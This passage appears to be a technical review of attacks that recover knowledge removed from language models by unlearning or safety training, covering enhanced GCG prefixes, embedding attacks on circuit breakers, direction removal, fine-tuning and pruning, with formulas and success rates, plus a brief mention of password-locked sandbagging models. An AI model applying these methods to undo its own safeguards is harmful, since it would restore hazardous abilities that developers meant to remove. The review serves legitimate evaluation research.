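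In pilot runs, plain NPO quickly ruined the model, so the team added a retain loss. The finished models still lost some general ability. The biology versions scored 52.0% (NPO) and 49.2% (DPO) on MMLU, compared with 58.1% for the original model and 57.1% for RMU.

### An earlier attack with a teacher model

Enhanced GCG builds on *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), an attack designed to get past refusals. GCG usually searches for a prompt that makes the model start its answer with an agreeable phrase. Thompson and Sklar found that the search often produced prompts containing part of that phrase, so the model repeated those words and then refused. The loss could be close to zero even though the attack had failed.

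The choice of opening also made the search much easier or harder. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B began its reply with "Here" with a probability of about 4 in a million, and with "Sure" with a probability of about 8 in a million billion. These probabilities correspond to GCG losses of 12.4 and 32.5. An attacker who insisted on "Sure" would spend much of the search raising the probability of that one word.

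Thompson and Sklar replaced most of the fixed target with a teacher. They fine-tuned a copy of the attacked model on 2,500 harmful replies, which removed its tendency to refuse, and let this copy write the start of an answer. The search then looked for a prompt that would make the unmodified model process that answer as the copy did. In one version of the attack, the loss compared the hidden states of the two models at a chosen layer:

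L_match = (1/*K*) Σ ‖h_attacked(*i*) − h_teacher(*i*)‖²

The sum runs over the *K* tokens of the reply. The attacked model receives the request with the adversarial string, and the teacher receives it without the string. The attack kept the usual loss only for the first few tokens.

They also let the search insert, delete and swap tokens as well as replace them. The complete attack succeeded on more than 93% of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

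### The changes for unlearned models

An unlearned model already has a suitable teacher, namely the original model. Enhanced GCG looks for a string that makes the target reply likely and also brings the unlearned model's hidden states close to the original's. In general form, its loss is

L = L_target + λ · L_match

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues matched hidden states at the layers that unlearning had changed.

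The second term, L_match, addresses the problem that a scrambled model may produce the target words without recovering. In the made-up RMU example, training moved a hidden state from (1, −1) to the random target (3.9, 5.2), a squared distance of about 46.9. If a string only gets the scrambled model to copy the target words, L_target falls but L_match stays at 46.9. If a string brings the hidden state halfway back, L_match drops to about 11.7, even if the reply is still gibberish. The search can keep that string and improve it.

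This rewards partial progress, but it doesn't remove the step-like onset of the noise. In the earlier S-shaped illustration, lowering the hazard score from 10 to 9 reduces the squared distance by only about 0.016%, while lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces it by 31%. So the new term should help most once a string has begun to weaken the noise, and a search that starts far out on the flat part of the curve may still get stuck. Consistent with this, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran the attack in two stages to make it less sensitive to its starting point.

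Enhanced GCG also optimises a prefix instead of a suffix, so that the string can affect the model before the first hazardous word triggers the noise.

The third change gives the early tokens more weight. GCG computes the loss on each target token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly, which makes the later tokens much easier to predict. If a target has five tokens with losses of 6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is only 1.36, but the model would write the first token only about once in 400 attempts. Early mistakes do particular harm on RMU, where Łucki and colleagues saw replies deteriorate from a misspelt word into fragments.

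### Results on biology and cybersecurity

The team optimised each prefix on six questions and then placed it before the questions in the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how much the prefix restored of the accuracy lost to unlearning or safety training.

| Subject | Model | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (original model: 64.4) | RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% |
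| | NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47% |
| | DPO | 27.9 | 49.0 | 58% |
| Cybersecurity (original model: 42.6) | RMU | 27.7 | 35.3 | 51% |
| | NPO | 32.7 | 37.0 | 43% |
| | DPO | 33.5 | 36.7 | 35% |

In both subjects, the attack recovered a larger share of the lost performance on RMU than on the safety-trained model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if RMU had removed the knowledge and DPO had only hidden it. The reason may be that RMU relies on one fixed vector. If every hazardous question triggers the same disturbance, a prefix that prevents it for six questions has a good chance of preventing it for hundreds.

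NPO resisted the attack best in biology, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning there. But the NPO model had lost six points on MMLU, so general damage may explain some of the accuracy that the attack failed to restore.

The gains in cybersecurity are smaller partly because the attack had less to recover. The original model scored only 17.6 points above guessing on that benchmark, compared with 39.4 in biology. The RMU model still regained 7.6 points, about half of what it had lost.

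The prefixes worked across questions but were sensitive to the prompt's format. Chat models normally receive messages inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. When the team used the template, the best RMU score was 51.4%, close to the 53.9% without it, but no single prefix did well in both settings. In the largest gap they mention, a prefix scored 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it.

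The team found many prefixes of varying quality, so the reported scores are better read as the most they recovered than as a typical result. Picking the best prefix can exaggerate a score, though here probably not by much. WMDP has more than 1,200 biology questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, far less than the 24-point gain.

### Whether the answers came from the model

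Answers leaked from the original model through the prefix could explain very few of the roughly 300 additional correct answers. The search used the original model's hidden states on only six questions. Even if all six came from the benchmark, they could add at most half a point to the score.

A prefix also can't do this well by making the model favour one letter, since any fixed choice would leave accuracy near 25%.

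Some of the gain may still have come from something other than hazardous facts. RMU scrambles a question from its first hazardous word onwards, including any answer options that follow, so it also interferes with the model's use of general biology knowledge and its ability to rule out implausible options. A prefix that stops the scrambling would restore both, and a model with no hazardous knowledge might then score somewhat above 25%. A fair control would be a model that had never seen the hazardous texts but could otherwise reason as well as Zephyr-7B. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 24 points came from the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove, although they do reflect abilities that were still in the weights.

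Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, criticise evaluations that add substantial new information to a model, because they confuse learning that information with recovering it. This concern is serious when a test fine-tunes the model on relevant text. It is much weaker for enhanced GCG, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds to the prompt one string optimised on six questions.

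### Correct letters and poor text

WMDP only requires a model to favour the right letter. Łucki and colleagues found that the highest-scoring prefixes didn't necessarily restore the RMU model's ability to hold a conversation. Other prefixes easily got the model to answer the questions fluently, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

The team collected 24 prefixes that they had optimised on the RMU model and let the model write 50 tokens after each question. They then used the original model to compute the perplexity of this text, which measures how surprising the text is to that model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave each token a probability of one in a hundred on average, and lower values usually indicate more natural text.

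With the chat template, text became more natural as accuracy rose, but only up to about 40%. Beyond that, the most accurate prefixes didn't have the lowest perplexity, and the prefixes with the most natural text varied widely in accuracy. Without the template, perplexity levelled off as accuracy rose further.

The team also reversed the test, measuring how unlikely the original model's answers were under the RMU model. Without a prefix, their perplexity was about 2,300, so the RMU model would almost never have written them. Again, the prefixes that made the answers most likely didn't always recover the most accuracy.

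These results show that it is risky to judge an attack by reading the replies, as Li and colleagues did in the 2024 test. A fluent reply may contain no recovered knowledge, and a model that writes gibberish may still pick the right answer from a list. The same risk applies to automated evaluations that look for agreeable phrases or use another language model to judge whether a reply seems harmful.

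The attack's practical danger is also limited because it recovers answer letters but not coherent text. Someone who wants to learn how to do something hazardous would get little help from a model that can only choose among four options, because they would have to supply the right option themselves. But the letters are enough to answer the narrower question of whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

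### Which change made the difference

Łucki and colleagues report no ablation of the attack, so we don't know how much the prefix, the hidden-state term and the weighting of early tokens each contributed. The more flexible search they adopted from Thompson and Sklar may also have contributed. For instance, deleting a token doesn't require a gradient, so it may help when the gradient is uninformative.

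Two further runs would help separate the causes. One would optimise a prefix with GCG's ordinary loss, and the other would optimise a suffix with the new loss. The effects of the changes may not add up, because the changes depend on each other. If the new loss compares hidden states at the question's tokens, a suffix can't affect that part of the loss, so the suffix's gradient from that part is exactly zero.

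The paper also has no score for standard GCG on the same three models, so the comparison with the 2024 test is indirect. Li and colleagues attacked Yi-34B with two questions that required free-form answers, while enhanced GCG was tested on Zephyr-7B with multiple-choice questions. We can be confident that working prefixes exist for one RMU model. Working strings probably also existed for the two prompts on Yi-34B, but nobody has shown this.

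Enhanced GCG's success on NPO and DPO, which add no noise, suggests that it does more than undo RMU's noise. This success doesn't show whether ordinary GCG would have failed on them.

The results also do not confirm the proposal in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that an uninformative gradient caused the original failure. Łucki and colleagues changed the loss, the position of the string and the search together, and any one of these changes could have been enough to make the attack work. RMU does fit their warning that noise-based unlearning can look robust under standard GCG. It withstood that attack in 2024, but the adapted attack then recovered more accuracy from it than from NPO or DPO.

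### The dispute over the threat model

Enhanced GCG requires more access than standard GCG. Łucki and colleagues state that it requires access to the original model as well as the unlearned model's weights. Both were easy to obtain for Zephyr-7B, but a company that serves its model only through an API would normally release neither.

An attacker might be able to use a substitute for the original model. Thompson and Sklar made their own teacher by fine-tuning, and someone with the unlearned weights could try to fine-tune a copy until it answered again. They would then already have a model that answers, so the prefix would be useful mainly against another copy that they couldn't modify, since using a finished prefix requires only control over the prompt.

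Researchers behind RMU had answered a similar criticism before the enhanced GCG paper appeared, in the comments on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from July 2024 that examined the inside of an RMU model. One of them explained that the RMU paper had mostly considered customers who fine-tune a model through a company's API, with unlearning applied afterwards. Another pointed out that the paper had acknowledged RMU's weakness to white-box attacks and included an experiment to demonstrate it.

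This is a fair defence of RMU as a safeguard for models behind an API, but it is less convincing for the paper's broader case for unlearning. Li and colleagues argued that unlearned models are inherently safer because, even after a successful jailbreak, they "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users". This claim is about what the model contains, so a white-box attack can test it.

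The two sides also seem to expect different things from unlearning. One common standard is that an unlearned model should behave like one trained without the unwanted data. Łucki and colleagues consider this insufficient for language models, which can store knowledge that never appears in their ordinary outputs. They want a definition that also covers the model's internals or its behaviour under attack. By this broader standard, RMU failed on Zephyr-7B, even if it offers some protection against API users.

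How much protection it offers them is uncertain. Łucki and colleagues tried paraphrasing, translation and several other simple jailbreaks on the RMU model, and none made it much more responsive. But small typographical edits to the biology questions, which left the wording unchanged, brought the RMU model's accuracy within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same edited questions. The edited questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B. The Mixtral result suggests that an attacker could prepare prompts on an open model and use them on a private one behind an API.

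Results for other unlearning methods are just as uneven. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that one way of rewording the prompts raised the WMDP biology accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with ELM from 30% to 55%. That is about as high as enhanced GCG raised the RMU model's accuracy, and it required no gradients. Other rewordings scored between 29% and 38%, and a tester who had tried only those would have concluded that the model was fairly robust. On a Llama-3 model protected with TAR, the same kinds of rewording raised accuracy from 28% to at most 31%.

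## Attacks on input embeddings

Enhanced GCG still had to build its prefix from real tokens. In an embedding attack, the attacker can set the input embeddings directly to any values, including ones that match no token in the vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed, as in GCG. Only someone who runs the model can carry out an embedding attack, because an ordinary API accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself.

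### Small steps instead of jumps

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attach a few adversarial vectors to the user's question and adjust them until the model is likely to begin with an agreeable opening. Each step changes a vector *e* as follows:

*e*_new = *e* − α · sign(*g*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *e*, and α is the step size. The sign function turns every positive entry of *g* into 1 and every negative entry into −1, so each number in the vector changes by the same amount. The attack updates all the vectors at once and doesn't limit how far they can move.

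GCG ranks replacement tokens with the same gradient *g*, so both attacks depend on a backward pass through the same layers. But GCG uses *g* to predict the effect of jumping to another token, while the embedding attack takes a short step and then computes a new gradient.

The toy example from the first section shows the difference. The loss there was 5 − 2*x* + *y* + ½*x*² + 2*y*², and the gradient at the current token was (−2, 1). With α = 0.1, the embedding attack moves to (0.1, −0.1), where the first-order estimate of the loss is 4.7 and the exact loss is 4.725. For token C, the estimate was 2 and the exact loss was 4.5. Further small steps lead close to the lowest point, (2, −0.25), where the loss is about 2.9, compared with 3.5 for the best of the three tokens.

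The sign function also discards the gradient's size, so the steps are just as long if the gradient is a thousand times smaller. A vanishing gradient therefore stops this attack only if the computer rounds it to zero, but an uninformative gradient would still stop it.

If an embedding attack succeeds where GCG fails, the gradient must have been useful, at least for small steps along the path the attack took. In that case, GCG failed partly because it was restricted to real tokens. The gradient may still have been useless for predicting the effect of swapping whole tokens in GCG's starting string.

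However, ordinary models also show a gap between the two attacks, so a gap doesn't prove that a defence has damaged the gradient. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has only its normal safety training, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of harmful requests and the embedding attack on 100%. The embedding attack had 20 chances per request, because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply at 20 points during each search and counted a success at any of them.

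They also found that replacing each finished vector with the nearest real token didn't produce a working text attack. They had more success using adversarial vectors to make Llama-2 cooperative and then asking it to write jailbreak prompts in plain language. Those prompts succeeded on 43.6% of the requests tested.

### Results on unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues first attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, and a reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. The original model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%).

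The attack's target was an agreeable opening that didn't give away the answer. As before, one correct reply out of 20 was enough. Schwinn and colleagues also converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into text and counted any correct answers in it. An earlier version of their paper separates these answers from the model's normal output and gives the following percentages.

| Adversarial vectors | Any layer | Normal output only |
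|---|---|---|
| 1, optimised for each question | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| 20, optimised for each question | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| 1, shared by all questions | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| 20, shared by all questions | 25.5 | 16.4 |

The best result, 30.9%, is close to the original model's 34.5%, but the original model had only one try at each question. With 20 independent tries per question, a model with just a 2% chance of producing the right keyword on each try would produce it at least once for a third of the questions.

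Repeated sampling without any attack worked nearly as well. The researchers recovered 27.8% of the answers by drawing 100 random replies per question from the unlearned model. Combining sampling with the embedding attack recovered 38.2%, more than the original model produced in one try. This makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the vectors and how much from repeated sampling.

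Testing on questions whose answers the search never used gives better evidence. Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

Using more vectors made the attack weaker, and vectors shared across questions worked better than vectors made for a single question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting, in which the vectors make the agreeable opening very likely without helping the model answer. GCG's usual loss has the same weakness on RMU models, so being able to choose any input vectors doesn't make up for optimizing toward a poor target.

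The other unlearned models came from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on it, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to remove 1% of the benchmark from the model. They scored replies by ROUGE-1, which measures the single words a reply shares with the correct answer. Replies to ordinary prompts scored 0.28 on the gradient-ascent model and 0.26 on the gradient-difference model. Under attack, replies from both models scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and when the attack vectors were tested on new questions, scores reached 0.52.

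Like ROUGE-L, this score can be high for a wrong answer. Schwinn and colleagues also didn't test a model that had never been trained on data about the authors for comparison, or check whether pushing a model towards agreement makes it invent more answers.

### Forcing out text that the model never learned

An embedding attack can also supply the answer to the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used the complete answer as the target and counted how many adversarial vectors they needed to make the model produce it. They tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU, including gradient ascent and NPO but not RMU.

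The attack needed between 3.1 and 3.4 vectors on average against the unlearned versions of Llama-2. It needed 3.0 against the model that had learned the facts but not unlearned them, and 3.1 against a model that had never seen the invented authors. The count is a coarse measure, because the researchers doubled the number of vectors each time the search failed, and they could not use it to tell the models apart.

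The next experiment used random strings as targets. A single vector could make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten vectors could produce more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 980 bits of information, all of which must come from the vector. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can supply only about 15 bits. A vector in these models has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to encode a whole answer.

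This is a strong objection to any audit that uses the answer as its target, but a much weaker one to the Harry Potter experiment, where the target left out the answer and the vectors also worked on new questions. Text attacks can encode less of an answer, since 20 tokens can hold at most about 300 bits, or 46 random characters. Chen and colleagues suggest that GCG's weakness might therefore make it more suitable for audits, although it may be too weak to extract specific passages.

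### Circuit breakers

The clearest case of a misleadingly low score comes from a method related to RMU. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt their own hidden states when they begin to produce harmful text. They aimed to prevent harmful replies regardless of what the model knows.

They describe the method, representation rerouting, as an extension of RMU. It has a similar retain loss, but where RMU has one fixed target for harmful text, rerouting pushes each hidden state to a right angle with its original direction:

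L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so training stops pushing the old and new hidden states apart once they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions meet this condition. Rerouting therefore doesn't have to move all harmful text to a single point, so the derivation of a zero gradient for RMU doesn't apply to rerouting.

Zou and colleagues tested two models with several attacks, including one on the embeddings. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the embedding attack with a few changes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each version succeeded.

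| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breakers | 92.1 | 80.4 |
| Original attack, circuit breakers | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point, circuit breakers | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100 | 100 |

The original attack used ordinary gradient descent, whose step length depends on the size of the gradient. Schwinn and Geisler found it very sensitive to the step size and switched to the sign-based rule. If circuit breakers shrink the gradient, ordinary descent would barely move, while the sign-based rule would be unaffected. This might explain part of the improvement, but neither paper reports gradient sizes.

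Another problem was that the original attack initialised its vectors as the embeddings of a row of x's, so the model often gave the agreeable opening and then kept writing x's. Starting from a plain-language instruction solved this. Schwinn and Geisler used the first instruction they tried and kept the original step size, so the gain didn't come from a long search for good settings. They changed the optimiser and the starting point together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

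For the last row of the table, the researchers collected a reply after every five steps of the search and counted a request as broken if any of the 20 replies was harmful. This makes the attack stronger, but it also makes the count more lenient. If each try had succeeded independently at the original rates of 15.7% and 9.6%, 20 tries alone would have broken 97% and 87% of the requests. Real tries are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the counting rule matters.

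The lenient count makes sense for harmful requests, because an attacker needs only one usable reply. It makes less sense for unlearned facts, since someone who doesn't know the answer may be unable to pick the right one out of 20.

So the original scores of 15.7% and 9.6% came largely from a poorly tuned attack and a single try. The attack's settings can even change which defence looks better. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares circuit breakers with RepBend, another defence that alters hidden states, under six versions of the embedding attack. One version succeeded on 2% of requests against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend, while another succeeded on 12% and 2% respectively.

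Schwinn and Geisler had suspected a problem because attacks without a distortion bound normally reach 100% success, and work on image classifiers had identified failure to do so as a warning sign. They also point out two limits of their result. Access to the embeddings is an unrealistic assumption for a closed model, as Zou and colleagues had already said, so the attack matters mainly for models with public weights. The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so its success rate can't be used to measure how much protection circuit breakers add.

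Circuit breakers do add some robustness against text attacks. In the original evaluation, they cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and colleagues later measured GCG's success on the protected models at 23.3% for Mistral-7B and 0% for Llama-3-8B. Their embedding attack again reached 100% on both. On Llama-3-8B, the gradient could therefore guide small steps to a harmful reply for every request, even though GCG found no working string for any of them.

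Circuit breakers can also resist attacks while an ability remains intact. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applies them to models trained to perform well only when given a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original model's. Without it, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the ability, and a fixed edit to the hidden states recovered none, though that edit had recovered 99% from the password-locked model without circuit breakers. According to the paper, the circuit breakers' rerouting acts on every forward pass and undoes a fixed edit made earlier in the model. An embedding attack has an advantage because its gradient passes through the rerouting, so the search can adjust to it.

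### The evidence on RMU itself

The evidence for RMU is weaker. Che and colleagues tested an embedding attack on unlearned Llama-3 models, some of which used RMU. They optimised one set of changes on 64 multiple-choice questions and applied it to the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduces every WMDP question. Like a prefix, these changes came early enough to affect the whole question. But the researchers limited the total size of the changes, which made the attack weaker than the unbounded ones on circuit breakers.

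The strongest of the six attacks on the RMU model's internals raised its WMDP accuracy from 26% to 57%. Those six include fine-tuning, which was especially effective, so the embedding attack alone reached at most 57%. Across all 65 models in the study, embedding attacks tended to do well on the same models as text attacks, which suggests that the two exploit some of the same weaknesses.

Even a large gain on WMDP might not come from recovered facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They optimised shared changes to the hidden states at five depths, starting with layer 0, to make the models answer 32 questions correctly. These changes were "surprisingly effective" on other multiple-choice questions, although the models had never learned most of the relevant material. The changes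 failed when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. Such tricks can work on WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The prefixes that Łucki and colleagues optimised on RMU could in principle have exploited the same pattern, though their best score of 53.9% is higher than this trick alone would give.

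No unbounded embedding attack on an RMU model appears to have been published. Such an attack would directly test the claim in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that an attacker gets no useful gradient from RMU. The search could start from the same string as a failed GCG run and use a target that leaves out the answers. The resulting embeddings could then be tested on new questions without answer options. If the attack recovered many more answers than it did from a model trained without the hazardous texts, the RMU model would still have the knowledge, and the gradient would be good enough to reach it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the attack on circuit breakers also looked weak until someone changed its settings.

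## Recovering knowledge through weights and activations

GCG and the embedding attack change only the model's input, so both need a gradient that reaches the input. Someone who has the weights can also edit the hidden states while the model runs, or change the weights themselves. Neither approach uses the token gradient, so an unlearning method that flattens that gradient doesn't protect against them. If either approach recovers answers without supplying them, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

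Łucki and colleagues ran four tests of this kind on the RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B that they also attacked with enhanced GCG. On the RMU model, two tests restored nearly all the lost accuracy in biology.

### Weight gradients and token gradients

Fine-tuning and GCG use different gradients. GCG uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input tokens and keeps the weights fixed, while fine-tuning uses the gradient with respect to the weights and keeps the text fixed. The weight gradient can work well even when the token gradient is useless.

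The earlier S-shaped illustration of RMU's noise shows how this can happen. The share of noise in the hidden state, *s*, depended on a hazard score *z*, and at *z* = 10 its slope was only about 0.000045. If a single weight, *a*, sets the strength of the noise, the amount added to the hidden state is *a*·*s*. A token swap can change this amount only through *z*, and with *a* = 6.5 the slope in *z* is about 0.0003. Fine-tuning can change *a* directly, and the slope in *a* is *s*, which is almost 1.

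A real RMU model spreads the noise over many weights, but similar reasoning may explain why a few fine-tuning steps can turn the noise off even though thousands of GCG steps can't.

### Removing one direction from the hidden states

Direction removal needs no gradient at all. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the hidden states controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse, and Łucki and colleagues looked for similar directions behind unlearning. They ran hazardous questions through the original model and the unlearned one and averaged the hidden states after each layer. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, gave a direction *r* for that layer. They then deleted this direction after every layer while the unlearned model answered the benchmark questions:

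*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

As a made-up two-dimensional example, suppose the original hidden state is (1, −1) and RMU adds 6.5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.9, 4.2). Deleting that direction leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is close to the original. The small error arises because the deletion also removes the original state's own component along *r*. A real model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so losing one matters little.

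Deleting the directions raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, with no change to the weights. Deleting them only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers RMU had trained, was enough for a full recovery. Deleting the direction at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%.

This result also contradicts an assumption behind the theory that RMU leaves GCG without a gradient. Huu-Tien and colleagues treated everything in the hidden state apart from the random target as random noise, but deleting the target's direction left the later layers with enough information about each question to answer as well as before unlearning. This is likely because each layer adds to the running hidden state instead of replacing it, so RMU mostly added a large vector to the original content without erasing it.

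The directions came partly from the original model, but they can't have carried the answers over, because there is only one vector per layer, averaged over many questions, and the benchmark has 1,273 questions. Łucki and colleagues also found directions without the original model by comparing the unlearned model's hidden states on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. This recovered 52.5% accuracy with Wikitext as the harmless text and 54.6% with MMLU questions, so an attacker with only the unlearned model could still undo most of the loss.

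### Fine-tuning and pruning

The team fine-tuned the models on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikitext. Five forget-set examples raised the RMU model to 62.4%. Ten examples from the retain set, which contains general biology papers and excludes the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6%.

Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers can restore hazardous knowledge. RMU's retain set was Wikitext, so RMU never trained the model to process biology papers normally. Such papers probably trigger some of the noise, and fine-tuning that reduces the noise on them would reduce it on hazardous questions too.

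Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. The team scored how much each weight mattered for forget-set text and for MMLU, then pruned those that mattered only for forget-set text. In an unlearned model, these include the weights that detect hazardous text and disrupt the answer, so removing them can recover hazardous knowledge. Pruning 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy to 54.0%. Relearning can't explain this gain, because setting weights to zero can't add facts.

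The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology in percent for all four tests.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Direction removal | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

### Why the logit lens found so little

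The logit lens converts the hidden state after an intermediate layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. Łucki and colleagues applied it at every layer and took the highest-scoring letter from A to D as the answer. On the original model, they could read correct answers at layer 19, well before the end. On the RMU model, even the best layer gave only 31.8% accuracy.

The lens doesn't change the model, so it can find an answer only if the model has already computed it. If scrambled input keeps the later layers from using facts stored in their weights, the lens misses those facts, as do the linear probes in the original RMU evaluation. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) likewise consider probes too weak to detect information that is present only in the weights.

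The DPO model's 48.2% fits this explanation. Safety training only has to change the reply, so the model can compute the answer in its middle layers, where the lens can detect it, and suppress it later.

### How NPO compares

NPO resisted every test in the table better than RMU did, except for the logit lens. But it lost about six points on MMLU, while RMU lost one.

Some of the NPO model's resistance may reflect damage, because direction removal harmed the model further, lowering its MMLU score to 45.6%. The RMU model's score stayed at 57.3% under the same treatment. The NPO directions also seem to be spread across the network, since removing one at a single layer raised accuracy to at most about 38%.

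The difference disappeared after fine-tuning on a thousand retain-set examples, which fully restored the hazardous abilities of all three models. This suggests that NPO had made the knowledge slower to recover without erasing it. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary text but used multiple-choice questions for the NPO and DPO models, which also gave those two practice in the format of the test.

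### Tampering with eight unlearning methods

Other unlearning methods resemble RMU and NPO in this respect. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of each at different stages of training, and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They compared prompt attacks with model tampering, their term for attacks on a model's internals.

In tests of the best version from each of eight unlearning methods, the strongest prompt attack brought WMDP biology accuracy to between 27% and 39%. The strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%, compared with 70% for the original model. RMU held up best of those seven, at 57%. With representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, accuracy rose to only 28% under prompt attacks but to 66% under tampering.

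The exception was TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The TAR model stayed at 36%, but it struggled to write fluently and scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Fine-tuning also took little computation. GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes per attack in these experiments, while a single fine-tuning step on 64 retain-set papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods within 16 steps, though their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.

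On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what future prompt attacks might recover. But an undisclosed prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute beat fine-tuning on five models, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

### Whether fine-tuning teaches the knowledge afresh

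A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have lost the facts and relearned them from the new text. This is less plausible when there are few examples, since five research abstracts can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, and even less plausible when the examples are harmless. But a general biology paper might mention some of the tested facts, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to rule out relearning.

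"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" counts a fact as removed only if the final weights carry no information about it. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should be no different. To test this, the paper unlearns a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, retrains the model on four-fifths of them, and tests it on the remaining fifth. Retraining can undo the suppression of facts of this kind without teaching the model the ones in the test.

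Deeb and Roger applied this mainly to Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with overlaps filtered out. They unlearned the facts with RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers, and kept the loss of general ability below 5%. In every case, retraining brought accuracy on the test facts to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

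That figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, which makes the recovery look somewhat larger than it was, because guessing alone gives 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, the unlearned model would have scored about 57%, which is 88% of the original's accuracy but about 80% of its margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still in the model by either measure.

Retraining still recovered most of the event dates after stronger unlearning with RMU had cut the model's accuracy on the material it should keep to 25%. Severe general damage can evidently leave specific facts in the weights. Retraining also recovered most of the accuracy that the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B had lost.

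A control shows that retraining by itself teaches a model little about the test facts. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on some of the birth years. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, a little above guessing.

The birth-year control is cleaner than WMDP, however, because wrong years look just like right ones. Retraining on WMDP questions could teach a model to choose the longest option. The event dates offer no such clue, so they are more convincing evidence.

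Results differed for the invented birthdays, which the models had learned through fine-tuning before unlearning them. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but much more after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is shallow and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

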